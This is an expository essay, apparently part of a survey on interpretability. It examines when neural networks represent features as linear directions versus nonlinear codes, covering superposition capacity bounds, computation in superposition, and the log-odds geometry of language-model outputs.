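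Elhage and colleagues expected networks that compress features nonlinearly, for example by packing two values into one number, to decompress them before use. They thought such compression could be worthwhile only to save space in the residual stream across many layers. The saving ends when the decoder writes the feature back as a direction, because that direction takes up space too. On this account, a nonlinear code is most plausible for a feature that an early layer computes and no other layer needs until much later.

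Google DeepMind's interpretability team described something similar in a 2023 post on how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. A first name or a surname is usually not enough to determine the sport, so the model has to combine them. After the model's first two layers, the vector at the last token of the name is roughly a sum of vectors for the separate name tokens, and a linear reading recovers the sport poorly. The next five MLP blocks change the vector so that a linear reading gets the sport right about 90% of the time.

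The main reader is an attention head ten layers later, in layer 16. When the team replaced the rest of the computation on the name with a linear reading built from that head's weights and the model's output weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The 100% is not surprising, because the team had selected athletes whose sport the model already predicted with more than 50% confidence. The head also writes its result back into the stream at the name's last token, and the next five most important heads got much of their effect from reading that one linear output.

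The model also looked up the sport when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, though slightly less accurately. It seems to make the sport readable whether or not anything later uses it. Accuracy levelled off at around layer 8, long before the main head reads the sport, so another layer of decoding would probably have hurt the model very little on this task.

The post describes the MLP blocks as decompressing the sport from a nonlinear code in the early layers, but they may instead be computing it for the first time. The two descriptions are hard to separate. If a layer outputs h₁ and h₂, we can say either that it stores their exclusive-or nonlinearly or that it hasn't computed it yet, and the next layer has to do the same work in both cases. The distinction is clearer if an earlier layer had the feature as a direction and a later one converted it to another form, but Pythia's handling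 of athletes doesn't show that.

### Which features need a direction

The one-step argument applies only to features that later layers use directly. If later neurons use h₁ and h₂ but never their exclusive-or, giving the exclusive-or a direction does not help the network.

A network trained on the board game Othello may be a real example. It predicts legal moves for both players in turn, and researchers used linear probes to look for the state of the board in its activations. According to Lee and colleagues, probes that distinguished black discs from white ones were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes that distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99%. Ownership determines which moves are legal. Colour is an exclusive-or, because a disc is black when either it belongs to the player about to move or White is about to move, but not both. The network apparently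 represents ownership, the feature it needs, as a direction, and leaves colour in a form that a linear probe can't read well.

According to the architectural argument, a feature that later neurons use directly should be linearly decodable where they read it. But a feature may be linearly decodable without being used. For instance, probes have found exclusive-ors of seemingly unrelated properties in language models, and the need for features to be easy to read doesn't obviously explain why these are decodable.

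The argument might help explain why linear codes tend to be clearest in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues discuss, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. Many later neurons and heads can read a vector in the middle of the network, but after the last layer only the linear map that scores possible next words reads it. A property that's irrelevant to the next word no longer needs to be readable at that point. This explanation is a guess, and Lee and colleagues regard the question as open.

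Even for features that later layers use, the argument supports only linear accessibility. The right-angled path in the previous section is linearly accessible but is not a linear representation. Garg and colleagues list as an open problem the question of when a feature can be read linearly without being represented linearly. Olah considered requiring features to be "almost linearly readable" as a third condition for a linear representation, alongside addition and scaling, but was unsure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition.

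## What a nonlinear code gains and what it costs

Directions are easy to read, but a layer has only as many independent directions as it has dimensions. A nonlinear code can fit more values into the same space. In an appendix to their paper on superposition, Elhage and colleagues describe a simple code that packs two numbers into a single number, and explain why they doubt networks use such codes much.

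### Packing two numbers into one

Let x and y each lie between 0 and 1, and choose a whole number Z. The code stores

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

where ⌊Zx⌋ is Zx rounded down to a whole number. The rounding divides the range of x into Z equal segments, so t contains the number of the segment that x falls in, followed by y.

If Z = 3, x = 0.6 and y = 0.2, then Zx is 1.8, which rounds down to 1. Adding y gives 1.2, and dividing by Z gives t = 0.4. Multiplying t by 3 recovers 1.2. The fractional part, 0.2, is exactly y. The whole part, 1, means that x is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the best guess is the midpoint, 0.5.

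The decoder therefore recovers y exactly and x to within half a segment. If x and y are independent and uniformly distributed, the mean squared error in x is 1/(12Z²), which is about 0.009 for Z = 3. With a linear code where t is y, the best guess for x is always 0.5, and the mean squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. If t is instead the average of x and y, and the decoder returns that average for both, the total squared error is (x − y)²/2, which also has a mean of 1/12. No other weighted sum does better with a linear decoder. For Z = 3, the nonlinear code therefore has one ninth of the error of the best linear code, and its error shrinks further as Z grows.

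The gain comes from using the digits of t more fully. With Z = 10, the first decimal digit of t is the first digit of x, and the digits after it are those of y. *A Synthetic Pseudo-Autoencoder Invites Examination of Tacit Assumptions in Neural Network Design* (2025) presents a synthetic network that packs integers and strings into fewer variables on the same principle, and notes that its narrow layer holds no fewer digits than the input. Packing reduces the number of dimensions but not the amount of information they must hold, so the precision of t limits how much can be packed. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart. If t has that resolution throughout, Z = 16 leaves 16 distinguishable levels for x and 16 for y.

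### Making steps out of neurons

Rounding down is discontinuous, because ⌊3x⌋ jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/3. A ReLU layer can compute only continuous functions, so it has to replace each jump with a steep segment. Two neurons are enough for one step:

[ReLU(x − 0.28) − ReLU(x − 0.38)] / 0.1

This is 0 until x reaches 0.28, rises to 1 at 0.38 and stays there. An input on the slope gets a wrong code. For example, at x = 0.33 the step has a height of 0.5. If y is 0.1, then t = 0.6/3 = 0.2, and the decoder returns 0.6 for y instead of 0.1. But such inputs are a minority, and Elhage and colleagues found that with Z = 3 and slopes 0.1 wide, the code still beats linear compression.

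They estimated that packing and unpacking together take 12 neurons for each of the Z segments, so with Z = 3 the code starts to beat linear compression at 36 neurons. They allowed two neurons for every straight piece of every function, but a smaller network is possible. The encoder needs four neurons to make steps at 1/3 and 2/3, and a fifth to pass y along. The decoder needs four neurons to make the two steps that find the segment number from t, and a fifth to pass t along. It then subtracts the segment number from 3t to get y, which needs no more neurons. With slopes 0.1 wide, these ten neurons give a mean squared error of about 0.05.

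Whether 10 or 36 neurons is a lot depends on how many weights a dimension of the residual stream uses. In the earlier example of a transformer with 4,096 residual stream dimensions and 16,384 neurons per MLP block, each neuron has 8,192 weights, so 36 neurons have 294,912. Each dimension of the stream uses 32,768 weights in every MLP block and typically another 16,384 in every attention module, or 49,152 per layer. By this rough count, freeing one dimension for six layers offsets 36 neurons, and freeing it for two layers offsets 10. So the number of neurons seems a weak objection to the code when the network has to carry two values through many layers.

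### What the next layer sees

The stronger objection is that the network has to unpack t before it can compute with x and y normally. Suppose Z = 3 and a neuron reads t directly. Raising y by 0.1 raises t by about 0.03, as long as y stays below 1. Raising x by 0.1 either leaves t unchanged or raises it by a third, depending on whether x crosses a boundary. Overall, t correlates at 0.89 with x but only 0.33 with y, so the neuron can use x roughly but can hardly use y.

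A researcher's linear probe would likewise find x fairly well and y badly, and the researcher might conclude that the layer represents x as a direction and has mostly discarded y. The post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists nonlinear feature representations among the reasons a neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts without superposition. A neuron that outputs t would be an example.

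The same problem affects dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding the features in a layer. These methods collect many activation vectors into a matrix A and look for a factorisation A = SD, where D contains directions and S contains feature values, most of them zero. The factorisation assumes that the layer stores features linearly. Given the packed code, dictionary learning could find the direction along which the network writes t, but it would treat t as one feature.

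In Anthropic's May 2023 notes, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah concluded that their worries about dictionary learning were a reason to prefer sparse autoencoders to the full method. They thought sparse autoencoders had the advantage of finding only true features, though they had also found them more fragile to train. To retrieve features, full dictionary learning can solve an optimisation problem for every activation vector, which may take many steps. A sparse autoencoder takes one dot product per feature and applies a threshold, much as the next layer of the network would. If the next layer can use only the features it can retrieve with little computation, then a tool with the same limit is less likely to report features that the layer can't use.

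This argument doesn't cover layers that only carry a feature for later use. Elhage and colleagues thought that even if a network packed values there, researchers could treat t as an ordinary direction and reverse-engineer the neurons that pack and unpack it. They saw a fundamental problem only if a network did complicated computation on packed values without unpacking them, which they considered unlikely.

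### Sensitivity to noise

A value carried through many layers must remain readable despite interference from everything else in the residual stream. With Z = 3, an error of only 0.01 in t can change y by almost its entire range. For example, t = 0.66 decodes to x = 0.5 and y = 0.98, while t = 0.67 decodes to x = 0.83 and y = 0.01.

The table gives the mean squared error in x and y together when t is exact and when it is off by 0.01. It assumes perfectly sharp steps.

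| Code | t exact | t shifted by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one value | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Z = 2 | 0.021 | 0.033 |
| Z = 3 | 0.009 | 0.031 |
| Z = 5 | 0.003 | 0.043 |
| Z = 10 | 0.001 | 0.084 |

Increasing the number of segments, Z, adds boundaries to cross and increases the error in y, which is Z times the shift. At this noise level, Z = 3 works best, and at Z = 10 the nonlinear code no longer has an advantage over a linear one.

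Shifts of 0.01 are probably common. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/64, so one other active feature of strength 1 would shift t by about 0.016. About nine such features would make the Z = 3 code no better than keeping one value. The network could make the shifts proportionally smaller by writing t along a longer vector, but t would then interfere more with the other features.

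Reversing the direction of y in every second segment makes the code less sensitive to noise, because the decoded y no longer jumps at a boundary. For example, t = 0.66 then decodes to x = 0.5 and y = 0.02, and t = 0.67 to x = 0.83 and y = 0.01, so only x jumps. A shift of 0.01 now gives an error of about 0.012, compared with 0.031 in the original code. The encoder becomes more complicated, because whether t rises or falls with y depends on x. Still, noise seems to be a more serious problem for the code in the appendix than for nonlinear codes in general.

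### Whether training would find such a code

Elhage and colleagues also suspected that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights during training, would have difficulty learning the steps. In the two-neuron step above, moving the step left or right changes the output only for inputs on the slope. If the slopes are 0.01 wide, two steps cover just 2% of inputs, and on those inputs the output is extremely sensitive to x. The training signal for a step's position is therefore rare and erratic. Steep slopes also need large weights, and training commonly includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

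The encoder and decoder also have to match. If the encoder's boundary is at t = 0.33 and the decoder's is at 0.30, y is off by 1 for the roughly 3% of inputs that fall between them. A step in the encoder is of little use until the decoder has one in the matching place, so training has to develop both together.

These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't prove that training fails. There is no general guarantee that training finds linear codes either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers have built networks by hand that compute with features in superposition, but that none of the results it covers guarantees that gradient training will find these constructions. Linear superposition does appear in small trained networks, though, as the pentagon in the first section shows.

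Elhage and colleagues proposed a direct test using autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow layer, the bottleneck. The encoder and decoder would each have several layers, the bottleneck would be very small, and the data would be random and uncorrelated, leaving no pattern for a linear code to exploit. For example, the network could have two uniform inputs, x and y, and a bottleneck of one number. If that number is a weighted sum of x and y, even the best decoder has a mean squared error of at least 0.077, so a trained network with an error well below that must have a nonlinear code.

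Recent work comes close to this test but doesn't settle it. Das, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes*, analysed nonlinear autoencoders whose bottleneck is a single number. They derived equations for how an infinitely wide version learns, and proved that the loss of a wide but finite network stays close to that of the infinite one for any fixed length of training. The gap between the best loss a network with N neurons can reach and the infinite network's best shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. The equations therefore describe the loss well, but they don't establish which code the network learns. Das and colleagues call the structure of learned nonlinear representations a largely open question. Their proofs also assume that the weights stay within fixed bounds, which rules out arbitrarily steep steps.

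*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method of linear compression. The nonlinear autoencoders departed from PCA more than the linear ones did, and under a wider range of conditions, so training does move away from the linear solution when the architecture permits it. But this doesn't show that the networks packed several values into one number, because a network can depart from PCA in many other ways.

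An experiment of this kind should use the decoder the network itself learned. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, even an MLP with random weights can let an outside decoder read whether two features are both present. If researchers trained their own powerful decoder and recovered x and y from t, they would know that t contained the information, but not that the network could use it.

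### When a nonlinear code should pay

Everything so far has assumed dense features, which have a nonzero value on nearly every input. Most features of text are probably sparse, meaning that they are usually zero, and a network can then save space in a simpler way. Let

t = x − y

and let two neurons decode it as ReLU(t) for x and ReLU(−t) for y. Both values come back exactly unless x and y are active together. This is superposition, with representation vectors 1 and −1, and it needs no steps.

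Suppose x and y are each active with probability p, independently, and uniformly distributed when active. The subtraction code has a mean squared error of p²/3. The packed code with Z = 3 and ideal steps has an error of about p/54, if the decoder returns 0 for the lowest segment of x. The subtraction code is therefore more accurate only when p is below 1/18. At p = 0.01, its error is 0.00003, compared with 0.0002 for the packed code. At p = 0.2, its error is 0.013, compared with 0.004. The subtraction code also handles noise better. When y is zero, which is most of the time, the packed t lies exactly on the edge of a segment, so a tiny shift in t can change the decoded y from 0 to almost 1 unless the network leaves gaps between segments.

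Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that their one-dimensional example puts superposition at a disadvantage. They suspected that superposition does better in large models, but conceded that nonlinear compression might scale competitively. That concession seems right for dense values, because the savings from compression offset the neurons it requires after only a few layers. Their intuition about superposition is more convincing for sparse features.

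There is also less reason to use a nonlinear code when later layers don't need accurate values. If a later layer needs only to identify the strongest feature, even a very crowded linear code may be good enough. In *Alternative Models of Superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a purely linear network to squeeze 100 features into two dimensions, using a loss that counted only the error on one target feature and ignored false readings on the others. When they activated features one at a time, the correct output was the largest for 31 of the 100, and for more than 50 when training used sparser features. Commenters objected that ignoring false readings makes the task unrealistically easy, since a real network has to read features with little interference.

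A nonlinear code should therefore be most useful when a network has few dimensions, the features are dense, later layers need accurate values, and the network carries those values through many layers without using them. Few properties of text obviously meet all these conditions. Position, for example, is relevant to every token, but attention heads in many layers may use it, so keeping it packed would be inconvenient. Small recurrent networks are more likely to use nonlinear codes because they carry all their information about a sequence in one short vector, and some of them store positions by magnitude.

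## How many features fit when each must be read linearly

Whether a layer needs a packed code depends on how many features fit in a linear one. Garg and colleagues proved nearly matching upper and lower bounds on that number. In their setup, a layer with d dimensions stores m features, at most k of which are active on any input, with values between −1 and 1. The representation vectors and reading vectors can be anything, but every reading must be within ε of the feature's true value, whichever features are active.

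| How the next layer reads features | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any procedure, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| One dot product per feature | k² log m is enough, and (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |

The entries leave out constant factors, which for dot products depend on ε. In both rows m appears only inside a logarithm, so the requirement grows slowly as features are added. Doubling k, the number of features active at once, roughly doubles the requirement for nonlinear reading and quadruples it for linear reading.

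The result for nonlinear reading dates from 2006 and comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs signals from few measurements. Its decoder picks the feature values with the smallest total size that could have produced the activation vector. Suppose three features have the representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and only the third is active, with value 1, so that h = (0.6, 0.8). The feature values 0.6, 0.8 and 0 would also produce h, but they total 1.4 while the true values total 1, so the decoder correctly picks the true values. A linear reader that is exact for the first two features must use (1, 0) to read the first, so it reads 0.6 for a feature that is inactive.

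### Why the number of active features is squared

Garg and colleagues show that k² log m dimensions are enough by using the same vector, of length 1, to represent a feature and to read it. An active feature then changes another feature's reading by at most the dot product of their vectors, which I will call their overlap.

If all k disturbances have the same sign, they add up to k times the overlap, so keeping the total below ε requires overlaps below ε/k.

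Random vectors can keep every overlap below ε/k if d is large enough. Two random vectors of length 1 typically overlap by about 1/√d, so reducing the typical overlap to ε/k requires d proportional to k²/ε². The factor log m is there because m features form about m²/2 pairs, and a few of those overlap much more than is typical. The proof shows that 4 ln m × (k/ε)² dimensions are enough to keep every pair below ε/k.

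With k = 20 and ε = 0.1, overlaps must stay below 0.005. For a million features, the formula then gives 2.2 million dimensions, more than the million needed to give every feature its own axis. No arrangement could fit a million features into a layer with 4,096 dimensions, because the Welch bound, a classical limit on how far apart vectors can be, allows at most 4,563 vectors with overlaps that small.

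That bound doesn't prove that linear reading needs many dimensions, because reading vectors can differ from representation vectors. Garg and colleagues make all the representation vectors in a code point in almost the same direction by adding one long vector to each. They add another long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every reading vector, and the readings stay accurate.

Their proof of the lower limit therefore uses the m × m matrix of dot products between reading vectors and representation vectors. Each row shows how one reading responds to every feature, so the diagonal entries must be close to 1. The proof has three steps:

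- If a row had 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in size, at least k of them would have the same sign. Activating those k features would cause an error above ε, so every row has fewer than 2k such entries.
- Strong interference is therefore rare. By Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, there must be a group of about m/(4k) features in which no pair interferes by more than ε/k.
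- Within this group, the matrix has diagonal entries near 1 and tiny entries elsewhere. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that such a matrix must have a high rank, meaning many linearly independent rows. But its rank cannot exceed d, because all its entries are dot products of d-dimensional vectors.

The square comes from a short calculation. If an n × n matrix has ones on its diagonal and rank d, the squares of its entries add up to at least n²/d. The diagonal contributes n and the other entries at most n²(ε/k)², so for large n, d must be at least about (k/ε)². Alon's theorem adds the logarithms. This calculation gives a minimum of about 31,000 dimensions when applied to all million features in the example, with allowance for the few large entries in each row.

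Giving each reader a bias and an activation function does not help much. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower limit for yes-or-no features when a neuron only has to be on the correct side of a threshold, as long as k is below √m. The result covers any activation function that never falls as its input rises, but not gated neurons.

The lower limit applies to codes that must never fail, so it does not conflict with the subtraction code in the previous section, which sometimes fails. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works out a yes-or-no version of that code. If each feature is active 1% of the time, ReLUs explain 99% of the variance in each, while the best linear readers explain 50%.

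### The worst case and the typical case

Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions represents features with random vectors. Their typical overlap is about 0.016, three times the worst-case limit of 0.005. However, overlaps are negative as often as positive, so they mostly cancel. With 20 active features, the typical shift in a reading is only √(20/4096), or about 0.07, compared with 0.31 if all the overlaps had the same sign.

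Some combinations of active features are far worse. Among a million features, the 20 that overlap most with a given feature each overlap with it by about 0.07. If all 20 are active, they produce a false reading of about 1.4, more than the correct reading for a fully active feature. A random set of 20 will almost never be this one, but the worst-case guarantee must cover it.

The typical shift doesn't tell us whether every reading on an input is accurate. With a typical shift of 0.07, about 15% of readings are off by more than 0.1, which is 150,000 readings out of a million. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculated how many dimensions keep all of them accurate at once with high probability. For random vectors and a set of k active features chosen independently of them,

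d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough, where δ is the permitted chance that any reading is off by more than ε. The number of active features is no longer squared. The table compares the two formulas for a million features with 20 active.

| Permitted error | Enough for every combination | Enough for 99% of random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 76,000 |
| 0.5 | 88,000 | 3,100 |

A readout with an error below 0.5 is accurate enough to show whether a yes-or-no feature is active. By these formulas, 4,096 dimensions can hold a million such features with up to 4 active at once in the worst case, or 26 in the typical case. Reading a graded value to within 0.1 requires many more dimensions in both cases.

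Vompa tested the theory in simulations of up to 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. As failures became rarer, a refined version of the estimate closely matched the observed failure rate. But the simulations used random vectors, unlike those in a trained network. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions, so that each raises the other's reading. This helps on ordinary text but could cause errors on a phrase like "Christmas in July".

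The typical case seems more relevant to the architectural argument, because training reduces the average error, and failures on combinations of features that never occur hardly affect it. In the typical case, linear reading is practical when a few dozen features are active. With 100 active, however, Vompa's formula gives about 15,000 dimensions even for yes-or-no features. The corresponding value of k ln(m/k) is 921, so a nonlinear decoder might need far fewer dimensions, depending on the constant factor.

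Features therefore take up more dimensions when they must be read linearly, and a network short of dimensions could save some by using more computation to decode them. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can decode iteratively in this way. If language models do so, they could store features more densely than an ordinary sparse autoencoder can read, since its encoder has the same limits as a linear reader. The number of features active at once in a language model is unknown.

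### Computing with more features than neurons

Each neuron has one reading vector, so an MLP block of 16,384 neurons can't devote a neuron to each of a million features, let alone to each combination of them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) showed how each neuron can help compute several combinations. Their example is the AND of two yes-or-no features, which is 1 only when both are active.

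The obvious method uses one neuron per pair of features. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and give it a bias of −1, so that it is active when at least two of those features are. The next layer can read the AND of a particular pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each feature has a 10% chance of connecting to each neuron. Each pair of features then shares about 100 neurons. With three features active, the average reading from those shared neurons is 1.1 if both members of the pair are active, 0.2 if one is, and 0.03 if neither is. A threshold can separate the first case from the other two, so 10,000 neurons provide almost 500,000 ANDs, one for each pair.

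In general, if every feature has its own input, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. These results describe very large networks and can be useless at realistic sizes. In the first case the power is eight, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that for a million features the factor (log m)⁸ alone is about 25 billion.

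Hänni and colleagues also proved the result about random weights from the previous section, that a sufficiently wide random layer makes all pairwise ANDs linearly accessible. This may explain the exclusive-ors that probes find in language models, since the exclusive-or of z₁ and z₂ equals z₁ + z₂ minus twice their AND.

The accuracy of a shared computation depends on whether one counts wrong outputs or cases with any wrong output. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) analyses a theoretical network that computes the AND of every pair among about a trillion features, 1,024 of which are active. The network gets at least one output wrong on 85% of random draws, but on average only 427 of its roughly 6 × 10²³ outputs are wrong. With k of m features active, a width of order k log m is enough for a typical AND to be right. For networks of this kind, getting every AND right on every input again takes a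 width of order at least k² log m.

### Keeping errors from growing

A reading of 0.2 where the answer should be 0 may be harmless in one layer, but the next layer starts with that error and adds its own. A two-neuron step like those in the previous section can remove the error from a single value. For example, a step that rises from 0 to 1 between 0.25 and 0.75 turns 0.2 into 0 and 1.1 into 1. This works only if the readings for 0 and 1 are well apart. Hänni and colleagues show that features can be linearly separable with such a small gap that no single MLP layer can make their AND separable. Computation over many layers therefore needs features that can be read with a small error, which is a stronger requirement than separability.

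A network with more features than neurons can't have a separate pair of correcting neurons for each feature. Hänni and colleagues designed a layer in which features share correcting neurons, and alternated it with layers that compute. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this lets a network of width d handle about d^1.5 features per layer, or about 262,000 for d = 4,096. When few features are active, the design works on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

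Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, reached nearly d². Their network assigns each AND a random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. It then averages over the set and applies a threshold, which removes the error completely, so one can chain any number of these computations. Features that take part in very many ANDs need a different arrangement.

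They also proved, by counting bits, that no design can do much better. Suppose one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of a million ANDs by changing only its weights. Each list needs different weights, and there are so many lists that the weights must hold at least 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per weight, that requires a square matrix about 1,075 neurons wide. In general, n neurons per layer can compute at most about n²/log n features, although they can store exponentially many. The limit doesn't apply to computing the ANDs of all pairs, because that is one fixed task, so the weights don't have to specify a list.

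Researchers disagree about why the two designs differ in capacity. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference to what passes between layers, which is an approximate linear code in one design and a thresholded result in the other. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because a threshold also makes any reading with an error below 0.5 exact, and the papers on the two designs set different tasks. This caution seems justified, since Adler and Shavit's main result allows only two active inputs, and extending it to k active inputs multiplies the required network size by about k2^k log m. For k = 20, k2^k alone is about 21 million, while the corresponding factor for Hänni and colleagues is k², or 400.

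The post *Circuits in Superposition 2* studies the same problem for small independent networks, or circuits, packed into a large one. Active circuits leak signal into inactive ones, which return it as noise a layer later. The largest errors therefore appear only from the second layer on, and an experiment with one layer will miss them. An earlier post by the same group had miscalculated how these errors spread. The flat part of the ReLU again suppresses the noise, by keeping a neuron at zero if all the circuits that use it are inactive and the noise is small. The number of circuits that fit grows with the square of the large network's width.

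A follow-up, *Rotations in Superposition*, tested this design with hand-set weights. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits. Each circuit needed four neurons per layer, so together they needed a little over twice as many neurons as the network had. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector five times. On average, the circuits did better than guessing for the first three rotations. After that, noise activated neurons that should have been off, which let in more noise. Squaring the ratio of the network's width to a circuit's width, as the theory does, would suggest room for 62,500 circuits if only one is active, but that estimate ignores constants and logarithms.

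The post suggests that language models may store so many facts because the facts are not independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so the two lookups can share neurons.

Evidence from small networks is mixed on whether training finds shared computations of this kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts a series of experiments that began when Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the task accidentally included a linear mixture of the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

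Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network spread its errors over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

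## Explanations from the training objective and the data

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment suggests that the code a network learns can depend on what it is trained to do as well as on how it is built. For language models, the best-developed explanation based on training starts at the last layer, where the training objective acts directly on a dot product.

### Log-odds at the output

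A language model has an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, it takes the dot product of each output vector with the final activation vector h, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. If we divide the probabilities of two words, the softmax's denominator cancels, which leaves

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

The left side is called the log-odds of the two words. The difference between their output vectors is therefore a reading vector for the question "queen or king?". This is true of any two words, even in an untrained model. Training makes the log-odds accurate, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, penalises the model for giving the next word a low probability.

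A concept such as gender separates many pairs of words. In this example, the final activation vector is h = (3, 1).

| Word pair | Output vectors | Difference | Log-odds | Chance of the second word, if it is one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king, queen | (1, 0), (1, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | 88% |
| man, woman | (0, 1), (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 73% |

Both differences point along (0, 1), so a single reading vector returns gender for both pairs, apart from a difference in scale. More generally, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if the differences for all of a concept's word pairs point the same way, the log-odds of every pair are a positive multiple of one dot product with h.

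This condition doesn't follow from the softmax. If the output vector for "woman" were (1, 1), the model would read gender from the first entry for one pair and from the second entry for the other. Each pair's log-odds would still be linear in h, as the output layer guarantees, but no single direction would represent gender for both pairs.

Park and colleagues checked the condition in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts. Most of the concepts, such as country and capital, came from a standard analogy test, and four were pairs of languages. They compared each word pair's difference with the average difference for the concept's other pairs. The pairs lined up much better than random word pairs for 26 concepts, all except the relation between a thing and its part.

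Park and colleagues also studied the vector that changes a concept when added to h, which corresponds to the representation vector in the first section. This vector must be perpendicular to the reading vectors of all concepts that can vary independently of that concept. Adding the gender vector should therefore change the odds of "queen" against "king" but not those of "King" against "king", and this is roughly what happened in LLaMA-2. After "Long live the", adding enough of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. A reading vector calculated from French and Spanish word pairs also distinguished French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the one for gender did not.

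The training objective does not determine the angles between concepts. If we double the first entry of every output vector and halve the first entry of every activation vector, the dot products and the model's probabilities stay the same, but the angles between output vectors change. Differences that were parallel remain parallel. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes a related theorem from 2024 that shows that, under specific conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give the same probabilities or in none of them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

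Park and colleagues still compared angles, by choosing a rescaling under which independent concepts should be perpendicular, and found that most pairs of their concepts were nearly perpendicular. The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Lee and colleagues also cite work showing that such a rescaling can make even random vectors nearly perpendicular. These objections seriously weaken the evidence from angles. They don't affect the finding that word pairs are parallel, because that test used random pairs as its baseline.

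### Why word pairs might share a direction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to prove that training makes these differences parallel. In their simplified model of language, text depends on a set of yes-or-no concepts, and each word corresponds to one combination of them. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so the next word may be "king" or "queen". The probabilities of the open concepts depend only on the fixed ones.

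The network in this theory has no hidden layers. Each context and each word has its own adjustable vector, and the model scores a word in a context by the dot product of their vectors.

Their first theorem assumes that the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. The differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" must then have the same dot product with each of these contexts' vectors, so they can differ from each other only in directions perpendicular to all those vectors. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but in real text they rarely are, and Jiang and colleagues consider the assumption too strict for language.

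The main result concerns contexts that do determine the concept's value. If a context establishes that the ruler is a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" should be infinite. Training can never reach that value, but it can keep increasing the log-odds by lengthening the vectors. As the vectors grow, gradient descent also turns them towards a particular direction. This is an implicit bias, a tendency that comes from the training algorithm and not from the loss alone.

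For example, let the context vectors be (1, 1) for "female" and (−1, 1) for "male". The differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" both need a large positive dot product with the first vector and a large negative one with the second. Suppose they start at (0, 1) and (0, −1), pointing in opposite directions. With the exponential loss that Jiang and colleagues analyse and very small training steps, they later reach about (3, 0.06) and (3, −0.06), which are about 2 degrees apart. The angle continues to shrink as both approach the direction (1, 0), which separates the two contexts by the widest margin.

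Jiang and colleagues prove this convergence for any number of word pairs when the context vectors stay fixed. They also prove a version for trained context vectors, provided that the vectors start perpendicular and equally long. Then the difference between the two context vectors approaches the same direction as the word differences, so a concept's representation vector lines up with its reading vector. The objective alone could not ensure this, because stretching one set of vectors and shrinking the other would break the alignment without changing any probabilities.

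The proof covers only the part of the training problem in which each context fixes one concept and leaves the others open. With other sets of contexts, a concept's direction can depend on the value of another concept. In Jiang and colleagues' example with three concepts, the second concept has one direction when the first is on and a different one when it is off. Training on more kinds of context removes this dependence, so in this theory whether a concept gets a single direction depends partly on the data.

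In their simulations, they generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts, hid some of the values and trained the model to predict them. The directions for each concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 or more, both among words and among contexts. The first theorem can't explain this because the concepts were not independent. The result also held when they left out some contexts or words, and the directions were still reasonably consistent when there were fewer dimensions than concepts. However, the simulations were small, since even seven concepts give only 128 possible words.

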